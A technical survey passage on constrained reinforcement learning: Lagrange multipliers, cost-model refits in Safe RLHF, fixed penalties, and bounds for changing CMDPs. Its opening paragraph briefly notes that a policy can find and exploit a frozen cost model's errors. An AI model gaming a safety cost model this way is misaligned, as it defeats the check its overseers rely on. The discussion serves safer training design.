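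The drawbacks of freezing the cost model between refits depend on where training takes place. A language model can generate responses and have a cost model score them without any user seeing them, so letting λ settle between refits takes only computing time. A robot that learns on real hardware commits real violations while λ settles. In both cases, a frozen model gives the policy longer to find and exploit its errors, which is a reason to refit more often. The version of Safe RLHF with three rounds of labelling is a compromise between letting λ settle and refitting often. If a round stops while λ is still moving, the next labels describe a policy that the finished round would not have produced.

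One can also refresh λ selectively. *Decision-focused learning* trains a predictor to improve the decisions that an optimizer makes with its predictions. In *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), the multipliers depend on predictions that change throughout training, and recomputing them means solving the optimization problem again. The paper compares never recomputing them, recomputing them after a fixed number of passes through the data, and recomputing them only where the current decision violates a constraint, and finds that recomputing them in every pass is unnecessary. This setting is the closest published analogue to a refit, although its predictions enter the objective and its constraints are known. In the two-action example, refreshing λ only on a violation would update it after the refit to 0.45, because B's estimated cost still exceeds the budget. It would not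 update λ after the refit to 0.8, so the agent would keep playing A, which is safe but has a reward of only 0.2.

### Fixed penalties instead of a multiplier

If λ never moved, it could not lag, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues for replacing the multiplier with a constant. Its objective is

R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − τ), with λ fixed.

The penalty applies only to the excess, so the agent gains nothing from unspent budget. The paper's theorem states that the best policy for this objective earns at least as much as the best policy within budget, and exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The proof idea is short. The best policy within budget pays no penalty, so the chosen policy can only beat it if its extra reward covers its penalty. Its excess is therefore at most the extra reward divided by λ. (If rewards can be negative, the extra reward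 can be as large as 2R_max, so λ has to be twice as large.)

In the two-action example, any fixed λ above 1.6 gives exactly 60% B. The theorem requires λ = 100 to guarantee an excess below 0.01, but a policy that learns by gradient steps does poorly with so large a value. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of B rises by 0.08 per step until it passes 0.6, and the next step returns it to zero. The probability averages 32%, which gives a reward of 0.46. With λ = 3, it stays around 60%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* therefore uses a moderate λ in practice and reports that this is enough, but the theorem's guarantee is then much weaker.

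Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue the opposite, that fixed penalties are usually the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Their first objection is that there may be no penalty coefficient that gives the right solution. Their example is minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For every coefficient c, the minimum of cos x + c sin x lies at one end of the range, while the constrained solution lies inside it. A Lagrangian method with PI control (PID control without the derivative term) found the constrained solution at every constraint level they tested. Plain gradient updates of λ don't converge on this problem.

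Their second objection is that penalty coefficients take effort to tune. On a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class, they tried the same 20 values as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes. None of the coefficients reached the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The Lagrangian method was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might find a working coefficient. They also object that lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visible to everyone.

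Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties on the cost itself, R − λC, but explicitly exempt penalties on the violation, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With a fixed weight of 1.6 on the cost itself, the agent always plays A after the refit to 0.8 and always plays B after the refit to 0.45, and no later update corrects either. With a fixed weight of 3 on the violation, the agent moves straight to the new resting point, 43% B after the refit to 0.8 and 86% B after the refit to 0.45, because 3 is above the best λ in both cases. With a weight of 2 on the violation, it would always play B after the refit to 0.45, since 2 is below the best λ of 2.29.

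A penalty on the excess therefore needs a weight larger than the best λ for every model that training will use, and the designer has to choose it before those models exist. An adaptive λ has no such requirement, and its growth can warn of a problem that a fixed weight can't reveal. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means no policy can meet the constraint. A refit that raises A's cost above 0.4 could cause this.

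The experiments don't settle the question for refits either. Human evaluators preferred the responses of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* to those of competing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the method combines a fixed penalty with a classifier that replaces the cost model and learns from absolute safety labels, so the preference can't be credited to the penalty alone.

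## Guarantees when the true cost changes over time

Theorists have studied the reverse of a refit, in which the environment changes and the agent has to keep up using its own observations. Their methods bound violations without assuming that one multiplier suits the whole run, an assumption that also fails after a refit.

### The variation budget

In a changing CMDP, every episode k has its own rewards, costs and transitions. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, measure the change by its total. For costs this is

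B_c = Σₖ Σₕ max_{s,a} |cₖ₊₁,ₕ(s, a) − cₖ,ₕ(s, a)|,

the largest change in the cost of any state and action, summed over steps and episodes. They define B_r for rewards and B_P for transitions in the same way. The sum B = B_r + B_c + B_P is the variation budget, which has nothing to do with the cost budget τ.

If B's cost in the two-action example rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the variation budget grows by 0.2, whether the cost jumps at once or rises gradually over 1,000 episodes. If the cost switches between the two values every episode, the budget grows by 0.2 per episode, and the bounds below become trivial.

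Regret now compares each episode with the best policy for that episode. The violation is still the signed total, except where stated.

### Why one price no longer works

For a fixed CMDP, the proofs for capped multipliers use duality to show that if, for some constant Y well above λ*, an algorithm's regret plus Y times its signed total violation is small, then the violation must be small too.

Suppose B's reward is 1.0 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second, while A's reward is always 0.2. The optimal multiplier is 1.6 in the first half and 0 in the second. Suppose also that an agent always plays B in the first half and plays B 40% of the time in the second. It earns 0.6 on average, while the best policies within budget earn 0.44, so its regret is −0.16 per episode. Its average cost is 0.45, which is 0.05 over budget. With Y = 3.2, twice the highest optimal multiplier, regret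 plus Y times violation is zero, although the agent is over budget by a total of 500 after 10,000 episodes.

The sum counts each unit of budget left unused in the second half as worth 3.2, although it was worth nothing. Proofs for problems that change over time therefore either divide training into periods with little change or bound λ directly by comparing the agent with a strictly safe policy.

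### Periodic restarts

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, gave the first algorithm with guarantees for this setting. They keep a utility above a threshold. In terms of cost, their algorithm, PROPD-PPO, does the following in each episode:

1. It updates the policy by OPDOP's exponential rule, but without mixing in the uniform policy. Every L episodes, it first resets the policy to uniform.
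2. It runs the policy.
3. It sets λ ← (1 − ηξ)λ + η(C⁻ − τₖ), where ξ is a small weight, and keeps λ between 0 and a cap.
4. It re-estimates rewards, costs and transitions, using only data collected since the last data restart. These restarts happen every W episodes.

The policy resets keep the agent from starting a new stretch with an action it almost never tries. The algorithm never resets λ.

The length W balances statistical error against error from changes in the cost. Suppose the agent plays the same action every episode, and that action's cost moves by 0.00001 per episode. With Z = 18, as in the earlier table of margins, the statistical margin after W episodes is √(18/W), and the cost may have moved by 0.00001·W. Their sum is smallest at about W = 3,600, where it is 0.11. If the cost moves eight times as fast, the best W is a quarter as long and the error doubles. So if the cost changes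 by a total of B over K episodes, the error per episode grows like (B/K)^(1/3), which adds up to B^(1/3)·K^(2/3) over all K episodes.

### Two alternative assumptions

The agent needs some knowledge of how the constraint changes, and Ding and Lavaei accept either of two kinds.

If the algorithm is given a bound on how much the costs and transitions change within each stretch of time, it enlarges the bonus on the constraint estimate. In the tabular case, it adds the bound on the change in costs plus H times the bound on the change in transitions. For example, if a cost falls from 0.6 to 0.5 within a stretch, old observations can be off by at most 0.1, so adding 0.1 to the bonus covers the error. Ding and Lavaei suggest this assumption for energy systems and supply chains, where demand forecasts are usually available.

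If every episode instead has a strictly safe policy with a known lower bound on its slack, the algorithm needs neither the larger bonus nor the shrinkage (ξ = 0), and it caps λ at 2H divided by that bound.

Without slack, the optimal multiplier may be unbounded, so no finite cap on λ is safe. The proof must then control a sum of λ² terms and a sum of λ times the error in the constraint estimate. The shrinkage cancels the first sum. In the second, a large λ would magnify even a small error, so the enlarged bonus ensures that any error has the harmless sign.

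Leaving out the other factors, the bounds are:

| What the agent knows | Representation | Regret | Signed total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in each stretch | table | K^(2/3)·B^(1/3) | K^(5/6)·B^(1/3) |
| Movement in each stretch, other parameters | table | K^(3/4)·B^(1/3) | K^(3/4)·B^(1/3) |
| Slack in every episode | table | K^(2/3)·B^(1/3)/slack | K^(2/3)·B^(1/3)/slack |
| Movement in each stretch | linear features | K^(3/4)·B^(1/3) | K^(3/4)·B^(1/3) |
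| Slack in every episode | linear features | K^(3/4)·B^(1/3)/slack | K^(3/4)·B^(1/3)/slack |

An eightfold increase in variation doubles every bound. In the ten-state problem with a slack of 1 and B = 1, the bound in the third row falls below the trivial bound of 10K after about 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With B = 8, this takes about 126 million episodes.

In this table, B also includes the total change in the best policy from one episode to the next, which can be large even when the costs barely change. In the three-action example, the best policy mixes actions D and B when D costs less than 0.2875, and actions A and B when D costs more. If D's cost fluctuates by 0.001 around 0.2875, the best policy keeps switching between the two mixtures.

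Ding and Lavaei's proof outline for the slack case uses the penalty argument, with a penalty coefficient at least twice the optimal multiplier of every episode. The example with two halves meets that condition and still exceeds the budget, so the condition is not enough. Applying the argument separately to stretches of episodes in which the rewards barely change might fix the proof, perhaps with a worse rate.

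### Restarts with a tightened budget

PROPD-PPO uses optimistic costs and no tightening, so its violation bound grows with K. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues obtain zero signed violation by adapting Triple-Q, which updates its multiplier once per frame. Their version clears the tables and visit counts at the end of each frame but keeps the multiplier. It also adds a bonus to account for changes within the frame and multiplies Triple-Q's tightening by B^(1/3). The regret bound grows like B^(1/3)·K^0.8, which is the same rate in K as when nothing changes over time.

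The analysis also requires the movement to be spread evenly over the frames. With K = 100,000 and B = 0.2, there are 34 frames, and each may contain at most 0.006 of movement. A single jump of 0.2 has the same total movement but violates this assumption.

If B is unknown, an outer algorithm tries different guesses for it. After each block of episodes, it scores the guess by the reward earned plus a small multiple of the utility. If the constraint failed, the score includes only the utility term, so that it still distinguishes small violations from large ones. The regret bound rises to K^(8/9). For the five-state problem with a slack of 1 and B = 1, the guarantee of zero violation would require more than 10⁹⁰ episodes.

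### Safe phases and danger phases

Signed totals let the agent violate one round's constraint and make up for it under a later round's. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove zero violation in every round, but for a simpler problem called online convex optimization, which has no states or transitions. In each round the learner picks a point x, which must satisfy gₜ(x) ≤ 0, and only then sees the whole loss function fₜ and the whole constraint function gₜ.

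If the constraint changes by at most δ per round at every point, a learner that satisfies last round's constraint with a margin of δ is safe in this round. This tightens the budget by a margin ε that covers changes in the constraint instead of statistical error. The learner also needs a safe starting point and a strictly safe point in every round.

Solving the tightened problem exactly in every round is expensive, so their main algorithm takes one step on λ instead. It computes the best point for the current λ and checks last round's constraint with δ added:

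- If the result is at or below zero, the learner is in a safe phase and lowers λ to gain performance. The step must be small enough that λ doesn't fall below the optimal multiplier of last round's tightened problem.
- If the result is above zero, the point was still safe in the last round but could be unsafe in the next one. This is a danger phase, and the step must be large enough to carry λ at least up to that optimal multiplier.

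In general, no single step size meets both requirements. For example, a machine's speed x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is (1 − x)²/2, and x must stay below a limit that moves by at most δ = 0.01 per round. The best speed for a given λ is 1 − λ, or 0 if λ is above 1. If the strictly safe point has a slack of 0.4, the theorem allows a step size of 1 in safe phases and 50 in danger phases:

| Round | Limit | λ | Speed | Update after the round |
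|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no change |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | danger: λ rises by 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0 | safe: λ falls by 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.29 | safe: λ falls by 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.39 | no change |

The limit moved by 0.01 and the machine stopped for a round. A danger step of 1 would have been enough here, but the theorem also has to cover constraints with less convenient shapes. If the limit had dropped by 0.05 in one round, the machine would have exceeded it by 0.04, and no step size would have helped.

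The regret bound is of order √((V_f + V_g)T) over T rounds, where V_f is the total variation of the losses and V_g = δT. If δ is fixed, the bound grows linearly with T, so it guarantees that average regret shrinks toward zero only if the constraints change more slowly in longer runs.

The theorem also relies on strongly convex losses, which have a single best point for each λ, and that point moves smoothly as λ changes. The two-action example lacks this property. Hamoud and colleagues extend the result to general convex losses by adding a small quadratic term, but the bound then grows like T^(6/7). The learner also observes the whole constraint after every round, so it has no estimation error to cover, whereas an agent in a CMDP observes only the costs of the actions it took.

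### Rewards that change arbitrarily

A variation budget gives no useful guarantee if the rewards can change completely from one episode to the next. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) allows such changes but keeps the constraint fixed and known. The transitions are unknown, fixed and linear in d features, and the agent sees the full reward function after each episode. Regret compares the agent with the best single policy over the whole run, a weaker standard than the best policy for each episode.

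They point out that the price argument would require a comparison with the best policy of every episode, and the agent can't know that policy before it sees the reward. Their algorithm, PD-POWERS, uses a regularized dual update instead. In terms of cost, it is

λ ← max(0, (1 − 1/K)λ + η(C⁻(π) − τ − H/√K − 2H²/K)), with η = 1/(H√K).

The extra terms equal the largest change that one policy update can make to the estimated cost. The dual update is always one policy behind, and these terms prevent that delay from pushing λ up. They also loosen the budget slightly, by 0.01 per episode when there are a million episodes of 10 steps each.

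The proof bounds λ by a drift argument, as for OptPess-PrimalDual, in which the agent competes with a strictly safe policy π̄ that it doesn't know. In each episode,

(λₖ₊₁² − λₖ²)/2 ≤ −slack · η · λₖ + constant + (η/α)(Dₖ − D′ₖ₊₁),

where α is the policy's step size, Dₖ measures how far π̄ is from the policy before the update, and D′ₖ₊₁ how far it is afterwards. These distances nearly cancel when added over episodes. The agent also mixes a fraction 1/K of the uniform policy into its own before every update. This keeps each distance below log(AK) per step, or about 15 for five actions and a million episodes. The first term pulls λ down whenever it is large, so λ stays of order H²/slack throughout. The rewards enter only through their largest possible total, so their changes don't matter.

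The bounds on regret and signed violation both grow like √K. The regret bound contains a term H⁵√K/slack², and with H = 10 and a slack of 1, this term alone exceeds the trivial bound until K reaches 100 million. Yu and colleagues list two limitations, this dependence on slack and the possibility that violations cancel across episodes. In their experiment, PD-POWERS had lower regret and violation than three alternatives over 2,000 episodes of one small problem.

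### Treating refits as a changing cost

None of these papers covers refits, and the following argument is reasoning from their methods, not a published theorem. Let C⁺ₖ be the pessimistic cost under the model in use in episode k. Suppose that the policy update finds the best policy for C⁺ₖ exactly, that the dual update also uses C⁺ₖ, and that under every model some policy π0 is within budget by at least s. Since πₖ scores at least as well as π0,

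λₖ (C⁺ₖ(πₖ) − τ) ≤ Δ − λₖ s,

where Δ is the most reward that any policy can gain over π0. So λ falls whenever it is above Δ/s, whichever model is in use. In the two-action example with η = 0.5, Δ is 0.8 and s is 0.3 as long as refits leave A's cost alone. λ then never exceeds 2.97 (2.67 plus one step of at most 0.3). By the telescoping bound, the estimated signed total is at most 5.9, however many refits there are.

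For this to limit the true violation, C⁺ₖ must also be at least the true cost of the agent's policies, on average over the run. In a changing CMDP, the agent observes the new costs, so its estimation error shrinks with data, but a cost model's bias remains. After B's cost is refit to 0.45, the bound on λ holds, but the true cost is still 0.53. The upper bound on cost must also hold after all the refits together, so with ten refits and an overall failure probability of 0.05, it may fail after each one with probability at most 0.005.

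Slack under every model is just as important, meaning that each model must put at least one policy's estimated cost below the budget. Suppose a refit raises A's estimated cost to 0.45 and the next refit comes 1,000 episodes later. Every policy's estimated cost then exceeds the budget by at least 0.05, so λ rises by at least 25 over those episodes. Once a corrected model arrives, the agent plays A for more than 160 episodes before λ falls back to 1.6. Before adopting a model, a designer can catch this problem by using the model to score stored episodes of the known safe policy.

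The argument does not require a bound on the models' total movement, but a guarantee on reward does, because λ has to adjust after every refit. Ten refits that each move B's cost by 0.2 give a variation budget of 2 regardless of the run's length, but with a refit every 1,000 episodes the budget grows in proportion to K. A policy that learns in small steps may also need this bound, because it is still adapting to the old model when the new one arrives.

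Refits are in some ways easier to handle than a changing environment. The designer knows when each refit happens and can score the same data with the old and new models to measure the change, so Ding and Lavaei's first assumption is realistic. Old transition data also remain valid, and only the cost scores need replacing.

The policy and dual updates should both start using a new model in the same episode. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) analyses the case where the policy update uses a cost critic that lags behind a changing environment while the dual update uses the measured cost. This split is the default in three widely used implementations, which also set the dual step size more than 100 times larger than the policy's. In a linearized model with a step-size ratio of 100, the policy's effect on the cost varies periodically.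 When only the dual update accounted for this variation, oscillations in λ died out if the variation was 15% and grew if it was 20%. When both updates accounted for it, the oscillations died out even at 90%.

The analysis covers only small deviations from the optimum, and refits are rarely periodic, so it supports the advice but does not prove it for refits. Baelde also notes that if both updates use the critic, the true constraint is off by the critic's bias.

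A guarantee for every episode would be harder to transfer, because it requires the constraint to change slowly, and a refit changes it abruptly. When a new model's estimates are lower, the designer can phase it in by using a weighted average of the old and new models, which is a valid upper bound if both models are. When a correct model replaces the overstated cost of 0.8 for B, the estimated excesses must total about 0.9 to raise λ from 1.14 to 1.6. Spread over 200 episodes, this averages less than 0.005 per episode, compared with 0.2 in each of the five episodes after an abrupt switch. A new model with higher estimates should take effect at once, because the old bound may have been too low.
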